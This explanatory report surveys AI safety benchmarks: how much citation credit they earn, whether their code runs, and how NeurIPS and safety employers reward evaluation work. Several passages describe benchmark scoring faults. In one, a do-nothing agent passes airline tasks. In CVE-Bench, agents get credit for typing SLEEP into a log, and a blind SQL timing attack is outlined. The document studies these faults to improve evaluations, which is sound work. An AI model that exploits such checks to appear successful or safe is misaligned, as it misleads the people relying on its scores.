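*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much credit 31 safety benchmarks brought their authors and whether other people can run them. The benchmarks were released between November 2022 and November 2024. The study compares them with 382 other safety papers on the same three topics: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) and hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact).

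The other papers came from four reading lists on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. All 31 benchmarks appear on the same lists, so both groups contain only work that somebody recommended. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it leaves out papers that nobody noticed.

### Citations and stars

If benchmark work earns less credit, benchmark papers should collect fewer citations. Chu and colleagues counted each paper's citations, excluding self-citations, and divided the total by the number of days since the paper's release. This measure, citation density, keeps older papers from looking better just because they have had more time to be cited. They also counted GitHub stars, which users give to code they like or want to find again.

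They compared the groups by rank, which keeps a few very famous papers from deciding the result. Such a comparison can be read as how often a randomly chosen benchmark paper would rank above a randomly chosen paper from the other group.

| Measure | How often the benchmark paper ranks higher | p-value | Lead of other papers in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 57% | 0.237 | 17.2 |
| Citations per day | 56% | 0.309 | 0.019 |
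| GitHub stars | 67% | 0.004 | 54.6 |
| GitHub stars per day | 65% | 0.012 | 0.055 |

If the two groups were really alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time (p = 0.309). So benchmarks' small lead in citations may be luck, while their lead in stars probably is not. The groups may still differ in citations, but the margin of error runs from benchmarks winning about 45% of the draws to winning about 65%, which leaves little room for a serious disadvantage.

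On average, though, the other papers had more citations, with 47.8 each against 30.6 for benchmarks. Both results can be true if a few method papers became very popular and many more attracted little interest. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 safety researchers, three of whom described non-benchmark work as having a "higher upper bound but also a very low lower bound". A researcher who wants a respectably cited paper may do as well with a benchmark as with a method, but one who hopes to become famous might still prefer a method, even knowing that most method papers get little attention.

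The averages also differ by topic. Jailbreak benchmarks had a higher average citation density and more stars than other jailbreak papers, while hallucination benchmarks averaged less than 60% of the figure for other hallucination papers on most measures. There were only 12 jailbreak and 13 hallucination benchmarks, so one or two successful papers could account for much of these differences.

These figures are the most direct evidence available on credit for safety evaluation, and they count against the simple version of the critics' claim. A narrower version could still be true. Benchmarks could earn fewer citations per month of work, but nobody recorded how long the papers took to produce. Citations also don't show what hiring committees think of the authors.

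### Getting the code to run

Benchmark authors shared their code and data much more often than other authors did. Of the 31 benchmark papers, 27 (87%) had a public repository, the online folder that holds a project's files, compared with 168 of the other 382 papers (44%). A benchmark is of little use until others can access it, so its authors have an obvious reason to publish the files.

Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run each benchmark on a powerful server. They followed the benchmark's instructions, fixed what they could, and gave up if it still didn't work after four hours. Where their results differed, Chu and colleagues recorded the better one. The work took more than 220 hours.

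| Outcome | Benchmark papers |
|---|---|
| Ran as released | 12 |
| Ran after the testers fixed something | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 3 |
| Released data but no code | 3 |
| No public repository | 4 |

Chu and colleagues report that 39% of benchmark repositories ran without changes and that the other 61% needed some. The 39% appears to be 12 of all 31 papers, but seven of the remaining 19 had no code to change. Of the 24 repositories with code, 12 ran as released and 21 ran in the end. That is still a poor record for tools meant to let others repeat a measurement, but it is a good deal better than the 61% figure implies. Releasing only data isn't always a fault, since some users need only the prompts.

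The usual problems were things like the wrong version of a software package or a file path that did not exist on the testers' machine. Only five of the 24 benchmarks had an installation guide without flaws. Getting a benchmark to work took about two hours on average, including running time. In the survey, 32 of the 42 researchers said they typically spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable, so some of them would presumably have given up.

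Repairing a benchmark's code can make its scores harder to compare. OpenAI once changed the commands that programs use to contact its models, and code written for the old commands stopped working with the new package. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used this package, and six of those either did not specify which version they needed or mixed old and new commands. One tester rewrote the commands according to OpenAI's guide, while the other added code to translate the old commands or altered the package itself. Both got the benchmarks running. Two research groups could easily make different repairs too, then publish scores from the same benchmark without mentioning that their code differed. Chu and colleagues did not check whether the two repairs produced different scores, so they established only a risk of inconsistent scores.

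"Ran" also means only that an example program finished. The testers did not try to reproduce the published results. The study reports these trials only for benchmarks, so it cannot show that benchmark code breaks more often than the code behind method papers.

Chu and colleagues made that comparison with software, including Pylint, which scores code out of 10 for errors and style. Benchmark repositories averaged 5.9 and the others 5.2. The groups did not differ clearly in how complicated the code was, how easy it looked to maintain, or how many outright errors the software found. Benchmark authors had saved more changes to their code, and saved them about twice as often. They also seemed to answer users' reports faster, but whether that result held depended on which single paper the researchers left out.

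These results don't suggest that safety researchers take less care over benchmarks than over methods, but they are weaker evidence about upkeep. The time since the last change was about the same for benchmarks and methods, so the extra activity on benchmarks may have come mostly around their launch.

### What the citations follow

Among the 31 benchmarks, those with more prominent authors tended to be cited more. Chu and colleagues compared each paper's citation density with the highest h-index among its authors and found a rank correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. This could be the Matthew effect, but prominent researchers may also make better benchmarks or choose more important things to test. Chu and colleagues did not measure the benchmarks' scientific quality, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

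Citation density was not significantly correlated with any measure of code quality or maintenance. This fits the suspicion that a paper introducing a benchmark gets cited regardless of the state of its code. But with so few repositories and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only a strong correlation could have reached significance. Good code may well lead to modestly more citations.

Chu and colleagues found that papers with runnable code had significantly higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Papers whose code ran unmodified also had higher citation density than that group. The study found no significant difference in citation density between papers whose code ran and those whose code failed, or between papers whose code ran unmodified and those whose code needed repair. Only three benchmarks failed outright, too few to show whether failing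 code reduces citations. These results do not fully support the study's conclusion that researchers reward code that works, even if they don't care how well it is written.

Even the citation gap between papers with runnable code and papers with missing code is only a correlation. Releasing code may attract users who then cite the paper, or well-resourced teams may both release code and get cited for other reasons. Of the 42 researchers surveyed, 20 said better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference.

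Some citations also come from people who never ran the benchmark, and an author whose code is broken could go on collecting those indefinitely.

### A few datasets get most of the use

Researchers were drawn to well-known names before chat models existed. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 133 kinds of machine-learning task between 2015 and 2020, using Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. They measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here it is 0 if the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

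By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 in five years. This trend was weaker in language tasks, which are the closest to today's safety benchmarks. In the part of the study that covered institutions, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses.

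Researchers were making new datasets that their colleagues largely ignored, so a shortage of new datasets was not the reason. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets in use specifically for that task, yet 57.8% of dataset use involved data borrowed from elsewhere.

One reason for this is easier comparison, and another is that some datasets require money or private records that few institutions have. Koch and colleagues suggest that prestige also contributes, because results on a famous dataset make a paper more credible even when a less famous dataset would suit the problem better. They did not test the prestige explanation separately.

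If a few datasets get most of the use, the average citation count can be respectable even when a newcomer's dataset has little chance of being widely cited, particularly without a prominent co-author. Koch and colleagues therefore doubted that rewarding dataset work would be enough to broaden the range of datasets in use. They also wanted substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions.

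### Faults that running the code won't reveal

A benchmark can install without errors and still give a misleading score. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark in *BetterBench* (2024), after interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. They scored 24 benchmarks, mostly popular ones, from 0 to 15 on each criterion, with 10 meaning that a benchmark partly met it.

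The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers the code and anything else needed to run the test. For 17 of the 24, the developers provided no easy way to reproduce the original results. For 14, they neither tested the same model repeatedly nor reported how uncertain the scores were. If model A scores 71% on such a benchmark and model B scores 69%, a user cannot tell whether A is better or was lucky.

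MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, had the lowest overall score, though it was one of the most widely used benchmarks of its time. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had all reported results on both MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions whose overall score was twice as high, without remarking on the difference in quality. This is only one example, but it shows that a benchmark can become a standard without meeting many of these criteria.

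*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines whether 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences measure what their names imply, which psychologists call construct validity. A test of "harmlessness" that mostly detects whether a model apologises would have low construct validity.

Twenty-nine experts read the papers and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the sample, often had this problem, which is partly unavoidable because people disagree about what counts as harm.

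Leading conferences accepted all 445 of these papers, even though most lacked the statistical checks. This is fairly direct evidence that credit for a benchmark does not depend on those checks. However, reviewers may be just as lenient with method papers, which Bean and colleagues did not examine.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Such a score can count a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The review also found that 81% tested only for known kinds of failure and 89% used a fixed dataset.

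Not all of these are faults. Fixed data makes scores from different months comparable, and a test for a known danger is worth having. The problem is reading a good score as proof that a model is safe in general. Only 34% of the papers specified which risks their benchmark left out.

Which model looks safest can also depend on the benchmark. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents, AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers. They ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. The rankings scored 0.10 on a measure of agreement, where 1 means that all the rankings agree and 0.25 is the average for four unrelated rankings.

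The four benchmarks covered three risks, so some disagreement between their rankings is to be expected. A model may refuse criminal requests and still follow instructions hidden in a web page. But a company could report whichever ranking made it look best. Li and colleagues also found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks reported only safety, not whether the agent completed its task. On some of those, an agent that couldn't complete any task could appear very safe.

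### How a scoring fault changes a safety conclusion

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring flaw in τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service requests such as changing an airline booking. Some requests are impossible under the airline's rules, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. For these tasks, the scoring program checked only that nothing had changed. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

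Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in how they judged success, seven had faults in the tasks themselves, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

Their most instructive example for AI safety is CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can break into websites by exploiting real security flaws. One kind of attack extracts information from a database that does not display it. The attacker sends a command that amounts to "if the first letter of the password is A, wait five seconds". A slow reply means the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next letter.

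CVE-Bench counted an attack as successful if the word SLEEP, the command that tells a database to wait, appeared in the database's log. But the log records what the database receives, whether or not it carries out the command. An agent could get credit for a break-in by typing SLEEP into a search box, even if the database treated it as ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues found that this fault inflated agents' success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

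A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a decision. Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts and the log contains SLEEP in 20 of them, so the benchmark reports a success rate of 50%. In 13 of those 20, the database never waited. The agent really succeeded seven times, or 17.5%, so the benchmark overstates its success rate by the same 32.5 points. A developer who had promised extra security for any model above 40% would now apply it to a model whose real rate is well below that threshold.

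Suppose the developer then tries a safeguard that prevents the database from running the SLEEP command. Real attacks drop from seven to none. But the agent still types SLEEP as often as before, so the benchmark score stays at 50%, and the developer might reasonably discard the safeguard even though it works.

The correction was to check whether the attack had taken effect. This took knowledge of databases and some suspicion of a plausible score that readers of the results table would have had no reason to question. The same team noticed a second fault only because agents kept succeeding at one attack, which was meant to make the website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server themselves, and closing this shortcut lowered their success rate by a further 10%.

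Other faults appear after release, even if the benchmark itself doesn't change. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, includes tasks on real websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in its Chrome browser section. This made one agent's score in that section 28 percentage points too low. A similar error in a test for dangerous abilities would make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it was.

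### Why the faults persist

Chu and colleagues blame academic rewards for the poor state of benchmark code. Reviewers do not assess the code and citations do not depend on its quality, so authors gain little by improving it. The people who lose time to bad code are often early in their careers and have little say over what the field rewards. Chu and colleagues' interpretation is reasonable, and the acceptance of so many benchmarks without statistical checks supports it. But nobody asked the 31 benchmarks' authors why they left the faults in.

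Reuel and colleagues assume a more innocent cause, that developers often don't know what a good benchmark requires. Only three of the 24 benchmarks they scored displayed an automatic notice showing whether the latest version of the code had passed its tests. Such a notice is easy to add but was relatively unknown among developers. If ignorance is the main problem, a checklist could improve benchmarks a good deal without any change in the prestige of the work.

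Websites and software packages will keep changing even if researchers use checklists. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up with these changes takes continuous work, which is hard to sustain when grants are short and researchers move on to other projects.

Tracking how developers respond to fault reports would help separate these explanations. Developers who hadn't known about a fault should fix it fairly quickly. If they agree that it is serious but leave it for a year while publishing new papers, poor rewards become a much more likely cause, though lack of money could also explain the delay. GitHub keeps dated records of such reports for many benchmarks. Chu and colleagues used them to measure how soon authors first replied, but not how long the faults took to fix.

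## What happened when a leading conference gave data and evaluation work its own track

If academic rewards cause these faults, changing the rewards should change what researchers do. NeurIPS changed them in 2021 by opening a datasets track.

The track's founders partly blamed review guidelines written for papers about algorithms for how few data and evaluation papers NeurIPS had accepted. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that focused on a new dataset, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Main-track review was double-blind, with authors' and reviewers' names hidden from each other, but creators cannot always move a dataset to an anonymous website. Datasets also need checks that algorithms don't, such as whether their creators have described how they collected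 the data and whether it will stay online.

The new track let reviewers see who the authors were. It required authors to explain how they had collected their data, how others could use it ethically and how they would maintain it. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that publication made authors responsible for maintenance, so upkeep was required from the start, at least formally.

### Submissions since 2021

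The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174, more than ten times as many papers of this kind as NeurIPS had been accepting before (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). In its second year, it received 447 submissions and accepted 163 (NeurIPS, 2022). The fast growth came later, as fact sheets from NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024) show. The main-track figures for 2021 and 2022 in the table come from Paper Copilot's *neurips 2022 statistics*, and the shares cover these two tracks only.

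| Year | Submissions to the datasets track | Submissions to the main track | Datasets track's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 9,122 | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 447 | 10,411 | 4.1% |
| 2023 | 987 | 12,343 | 7.4% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 10.4% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 8.5% |

The 2023 fact sheet gives 487 submissions for 2022 instead of 447, but 447 matches the acceptance rate NeurIPS published at the time. Even 487 would be only three more than in the track's first year, and 447 would be a drop, although NeurIPS later described submissions as doubling annually through 2024.

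The track's share peaked in 2024. Its submissions rose by 10% the next year, while the main track's rose by 38%. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports that the main track accepted 7,896 papers in 2026, 49% more than in 2025. The datasets track would have had to grow by about half that year to keep its share of the programme.

### How much of the growth the track caused

The conference's growth accounts for little of the rise in accepted data and evaluation papers. NeurIPS accepted 1,899 papers in 2020, the year before the track opened. If about 15 of them were of the kinds the founders counted, that is 0.8%. At the same rate, the 4,497 papers accepted in 2024 would have included about 36, but the datasets track alone had 460. This comparison overstates the increase a little, because the track also takes audits, software and other work that the founders left out of their count,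 but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than tenfold.

The founders were therefore probably right that NeurIPS had been rejecting or discouraging a lot of publishable work. It is much less clear whether researchers then did more of this work.

The founders announced the track in 2021, and its first two deadlines fell in June and August of that year. Few teams could have planned, collected and documented a dataset from scratch in that time. Most of the 484 submissions were probably projects already under way that would otherwise have gone to another conference or a journal, or simply been posted online. The track gave their authors a better place to publish, without necessarily giving the field any more data. The dip in 2022 fits this account, since much of the backlog would already have been submitted, but it may also reflect the move from two deadlines to one.

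The larger rise, in 2023 and 2024, came after people had had time to respond, but it is hard to explain because two changes happened almost together. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave researchers many new reasons to test language models. NeurIPS also improved the standing of the track's papers. The founders had planned to publish them in proceedings separate from the main conference's, and the 2022 call for submissions repeated that plan, but NeurIPS decided after that year's submissions were in to put everything in one volume. Submissions more than doubled in 2023, which was both the first year in which authors knew beforehand that a datasets-track paper would count as part of the main proceedings and the first deadline after ChatGPT's release.

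The totals can't separate these two causes, but a breakdown of submissions by topic might. In 2022 only about 8% of the track's accepted papers concerned language, compared with 23% on computer vision. Better credit becomes the more likely explanation if submissions on subjects far from language models also doubled in 2023, and much less likely if nearly all the growth was in tests of chat models.

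Authors may also have noticed that the track was easier to get into. It accepted about 36% of submissions in each of its first two years and 32.6% in 2023, while the main track accepted about 26%. In 2024 the rates were nearly equal, at 25.3% in the datasets track and 25.8% in the main track. Growth slowed sharply the following year, as one would expect if authors respond to their chances of acceptance. But stricter rules in 2025 about where to store data and how to describe it could also have discouraged some authors.

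Some of the track's papers would surely have been published elsewhere without it. The main track had published few such papers, by the founders' count, but the founders also mentioned journals such as *Nature Scientific Data* that already published dataset descriptions. Publishing a paper at NeurIPS instead of in a journal may do more for its author's career without adding to the field's output. To measure the effect on the whole field, someone would have to count dataset and evaluation papers across all venues before and after 2021.

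### What the track accepted in 2025

After the 2025 review, NeurIPS examined the papers it had accepted and surveyed 851 authors and 155 reviewers. Of the accepted papers, 84% introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. If the track accepted about a quarter of its submissions, as the main track did, roughly 400 of its papers that year introduced new datasets.

The models of credit predict this result, since the track rewards people for releasing something. Each release also creates more maintenance work.

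NeurIPS encouraged authors in 2024 to describe their datasets in Croissant, a standard format that software can read, and required it in 2025. Most accepted papers supplied the required information, although in the first round of submissions 11.9% lacked a licence, 4.9% a description and 3.5% a web address. But very few authors filled in Croissant's optional responsible AI extension, which covers how people collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content.

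In the same year, the same people completed the compulsory fields and skipped the voluntary ones. Prestige can't explain the difference, because neither set of fields brought them extra recognition. A rule can evidently improve documentation without making it more prestigious. Effort probably mattered too, since sites such as Hugging Face generate the compulsory fields automatically, while authors have to write about biases themselves. In the audits of dataset and model cards, limitations were also among the things developers were least likely to describe.

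Reviewers generally had good access to the data. More than 80% of the accepted papers used one of four well-known hosting sites, and 77% of the reviewers surveyed found the datasets easy to open. Yet 11% judged the submission from the paper alone, without inspecting the data directly. That is only about 17 people, and the respondents were a small fraction of the track's 2,680 reviewers. But reviewers who answer a survey about reviewing are probably more careful than most, so the true share could well be higher. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't notice that, for example, many of the "harmless" answers in a safety dataset are nonsense.

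Authors were fairly positive about the new requirements. Among those surveyed, 58% thought the requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% said review quality needed to improve. Some in this last group complained that reviewers still cared more about methodological novelty than real-world impact, the preference the founders had set out to escape. NeurIPS does not report how many made this complaint. The survey also went out after authors had received their decisions, so some may have blamed reviewers for a disappointing result.

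Reviewers may also look for novelty for a less cynical reason. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) notes that a dataset is seldom technically wrong in the way a proof or an algorithm can be. Its value is also a matter of opinion, since a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one for a popular problem. Scores therefore tend to be high and close together. To deal with this, the track's organisers asked senior reviewers to rank the papers they oversaw and to write a detailed defence of any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25. But an ordinary reviewer who has to choose between two sound datasets may well choose the more original one.

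### The rules for 2026

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. Evaluation would now be "a scientific object of study" (NeurIPS, 2026), so papers could study tests as well as present them. A paper might show that a benchmark has become too easy to separate the best models, or that a different scoring rule reverses a published ranking. The track welcomes critiques, negative results and attempts to reproduce earlier evaluations, and it doesn't require a paper to show that one model beats another. An audit like the one by Zhu and colleagues, which found that an agent could pass airline tasks by doing nothing, fits this description well.

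The reviewer guidelines seem to address the complaint about novelty. NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality does not necessarily require a new method, and that exposing the failures of existing methods is equally valuable. Papers that present evaluation software now have their own criteria. Reviewers should ask whether the tool is "robust and well-engineered, not just a demo", and whether users could install and extend it from its documentation. This lets reviewers credit engineering work that the four counts of safety papers could not measure.

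The track still doesn't reward routine maintenance. A tool has to go meaningfully beyond existing ones, so a team that kept Inspect Evals working for another year would have no paper to submit. The team could perhaps publish a study of the faults it had found, if there were enough of them and fixing them changed some published conclusions, but it would get no credit for preventing faults.

NeurIPS has also become stricter about datasets. Authors must explain which conclusions their data can support and what its limits are, and the track excludes large collections released without this explanation. According to the NeurIPS (2026) FAQ, anyone submitting training data must show that it improves results on some task, not just that it has the "potential" to. This should discourage people from publishing data nobody needs. It could also disadvantage small groups that are good at collecting data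 but can't afford to train models on it.

The track now requires responsible-AI information about datasets. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) describes the minimum set of fields, including a dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended uses, and offers authors an online editor and a program that checks the file. Reviewers receive an automatic report on whether the fields are present and the links work, but are supposed to judge for themselves whether the answers are adequate. The organisers may reject a paper without further review if the fields contain placeholder text. Most authors will probably comply, since nearly all used the compulsory fields in 2025. They may not be candid, because they must now describe the weaknesses of their data to the people deciding whether to accept their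 papers, although NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward openness about limitations.

The rules on code are less consistent. In the call for papers, NeurIPS requires authors to release code if their main contribution is something others will run, such as a benchmark suite. But the reviewers' guidelines only "strongly encourage" code for benchmark papers and let authors justify leaving it out. The guidelines are much firmer on evaluation software, where reviewers should reject a paper without code unless the reason is convincing. Some benchmark papers may therefore still be accepted without the code needed to run the test.

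Double-blind review is now the default, which is perhaps the most surprising change, since the founders had blamed it for keeping datasets out. Authors can ask for an exception only if their paper centres on data they cannot anonymise. Hiding names may help researchers without famous co-authors. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks by prominent researchers were cited more, and anonymous review at least prevents reviewers from adding to that advantage. It will make little difference for a widely used tool, which most reviewers would recognise.

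Nearly all of these rules apply before publication. NeurIPS can remove a paper if its authors fail to make the data public by the final deadline, or if they change the data so much before the proceedings appear that the reviews no longer hold. In its call for papers, NeurIPS also asks that datasets remain available in the long term, but it sets no later date for checking them. The founders made authors responsible for maintenance, and five years later the conference still relies on authors to do it unprompted.

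### Recognition or second-class status

The case for a separate track is that it gives people who do this work a recognised place to publish and reviewers who know what to look for. Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track*, wrote after one year that the track had become prestigious and that the community treated its papers as "first-class work on par with algorithms work". They were organising the track and wanted submissions, so their account is not fully independent. They also wrote that work on datasets was often still undervalued and taken for granted.

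Prizes are better evidence. NeurIPS created an award for the track in its first year, as Analytics India Magazine reported. In 2023 one of the track's two prizes went to DecodingTrust, a benchmark that tests OpenAI's GPT models for toxic answers, leaks of private information and other faults. The 2024 prize went to PRISM, a collection of feedback on chat models from people in 75 countries. Both are plainly relevant to AI safety. In 2025 one of the conference's four best papers came from the datasets track, according to NeurIPS (2025). The following year NeurIPS (2026) gave the track one best-paper award and two runner-up places, compared with six honours for the much larger main track.

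From 2023 to 2026, datasets-track papers won at least seven of 27 such honours, about a quarter, though the track supplied only about a tenth of accepted papers in the two years with totals available for both tracks. A dataset paper therefore had a better chance of a prize than a main-track paper, largely because NeurIPS has set aside prizes for the track. This doesn't show that people admire a datasets prize as much as a main-track one. Still, a young researcher can put "best paper at NeurIPS" on a CV for building a safety benchmark, which was hardly possible before 2021.

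The argument against a separate track is that it marks its papers as a different and perhaps lesser kind of work. In the first few years, the papers had their own proceedings and the track accepted a noticeably larger share of submissions than the main track, which encouraged that view. Even in the shared volume, a label shows which track each paper came from. Years after the track opened, some of the dataset curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed still felt that their discipline looked down on data.

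Small signs of lower status remain. The conference's 2025 fact sheet gives totals of 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers, which cover only the main track, although the previous year's sheet had added the two tracks together. Yet its total of 240 senior area chairs, the people who oversee reviewing, apparently includes both tracks, since it equals the main track's 199 plus the datasets track's 41. Leaving out the datasets track's papers was presumably an oversight, but it's hard to imagine anyone leaving out the main track's papers by mistake. Papers from the datasets track will appear in exactly the same proceedings as main-track papers in 2026, as they have since 2022, but authors evidently still want to be sure of this, because it is the first question in the list that NeurIPS published for them that year.

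The organisers have responded by making the two tracks as alike as possible, with the same deadlines, similar acceptance rates and equally strict review. This makes it harder to dismiss the track as an easy way into NeurIPS, but it also restores some conditions that the founders thought unsuitable for data work. If reviewers apply the main track's habits along with its standards, they may treat dataset papers much as they did before those papers had their own track.

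A separate track can also change what people expect of the main one. In 2024 authors could still submit datasets to the main conference, but by 2026 NeurIPS expected some main-track work to move to the renamed datasets track. It gives as an example the paper on ImageNet, the 2009 collection of labelled photographs that much of modern computer vision grew out of. Authors can't switch tracks after submitting, and they risk rejection if they choose the wrong one. In unclear cases, NeurIPS advises them to choose based on how they want reviewers to judge the work. An author who believes main-track papers count for more therefore has a reason to add a new method to a good dataset and present the method as the main contribution.

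An official track does not guarantee many papers. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event for researchers who check whether published results hold up, became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. Checking other people's results is closer to upkeep than releasing a new benchmark is. ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, compared with 174 in the datasets track's first year. One year is too short a trial, though, and some researchers may have preferred to send such work to the Evaluations and Datasets track, which also accepts it.

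The track's value to a researcher depends a good deal on employers. A hiring committee that simply counts NeurIPS papers will treat papers from both tracks the same, but a committee that checks the track may not. The results NeurIPS published from its 2025 survey cover hosting and reviewing, not whether a datasets-track paper had helped any of the 851 authors get a job.

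## What hiring and training programmes in AI safety select for

Employers can reward work that conferences overlook. A company that needs its evaluations to run every night can hire an engineer who has never published anything. Job advertisements and interviews with hiring managers show fairly clearly what employers ask for, but reveal much less about whom employers turn down.

### Three types of researcher

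MATS is a selective, months-long training fellowship in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers to AI safety. Its staff interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, to learn which skills its fellows would need. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and all the interviewees were anonymous.

MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

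| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Universities also mainly wanted iterators, though they valued connectors more than companies did.

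Of the three types, connectors are the most like the prestigious researcher the critics describe, and few employers wanted more of them. MATS noticed that people seemed to gain status from having a complete theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. It also thought the field was attracting too many inexperienced connectors. Newcomers may therefore have been drawn to big ideas while employers needed people to work through a backlog of experiments. But the interviews probably understate the value of connectors because, as one reader pointed out, asking existing organisations how many they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

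None of the three types describes someone who maintains tools or curates data. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that MATS had undervalued research engineers, and said that one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without them. MATS replied that it saw research engineers as a kind of iterator, and that fellows who worked on evaluations could become good ones.

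MATS also suggested that, between two researchers with equal time in academia and work of similar quality, the one with more papers or code commits is the better iterator. This rule can give code as much weight as papers, but it still favours people who produce a lot over those who make a few important repairs.

### A reference instead of a paper

MATS Research carried out a second study in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. MATS also has a stake in the subject because it trains people for these employers.

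By then, employers' main difficulty was a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors, so organisations looked for recruits who could work almost unsupervised. To judge candidates, they relied far more on having worked with them, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had, than on credentials, interviews or even publications.

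This finding weakens the idea that people need method papers to get safety jobs. A colleague who has watched someone trace a strange score to a faulty scoring program knows how good that person is, even if the repair never appears in a paper. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers neglect tasks that their employer cannot measure, but a former colleague can often judge such work quite well.

But references are also biased. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but a great deal to evaluations from safety researchers they knew. A careful engineer at a university with no well-known safety researcher could easily lose out. This resembles the Matthew effect, except that the advantage comes from a famous supervisor rather than a famous co-author.

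Some employers wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow. MATS Research's list of qualities for this evaluation includes speed, communication, independence and research taste (the ability to choose promising questions). It leaves out reliable code and good documentation, though mentors could add them.

People hoping to enter AI safety through engineering face another obstacle at the largest AI companies, which separate safety research from the work of building safeguards into products. The product work, such as reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, requires senior software engineers, and the companies fill these jobs largely from their own staff, who already know the systems. Fellows have a better chance at research posts, particularly if they have specific expertise such as evaluating language models.

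Evaluation skills can help a fellow get hired, but a fellowship is a poor route into production engineering. Lack of access is a more obvious reason for this than low prestige, since outsiders cannot practise on a company's private code. MATS Research reports a suggestion that programmes give fellows a large codebase to work on together, so that they could demonstrate some of these engineering skills.

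### Whom the fellowships let in

One writer argued in 2025 that the training programmes are to blame for a shortage of people outside research. The writer, who had spent about 30 hours looking into the subject, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and found only three for people who did not want to be researchers. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

The argument is that demand for research fellowships reinforces itself. Newcomers see the fellowships as the normal way into the field, so they apply even if they are better suited to other work. The fellowships choose the best researchers, and employers then treat completing one as proof of commitment to the field. Former fellows therefore also have an advantage in management and policy jobs, which makes the fellowships still more attractive.

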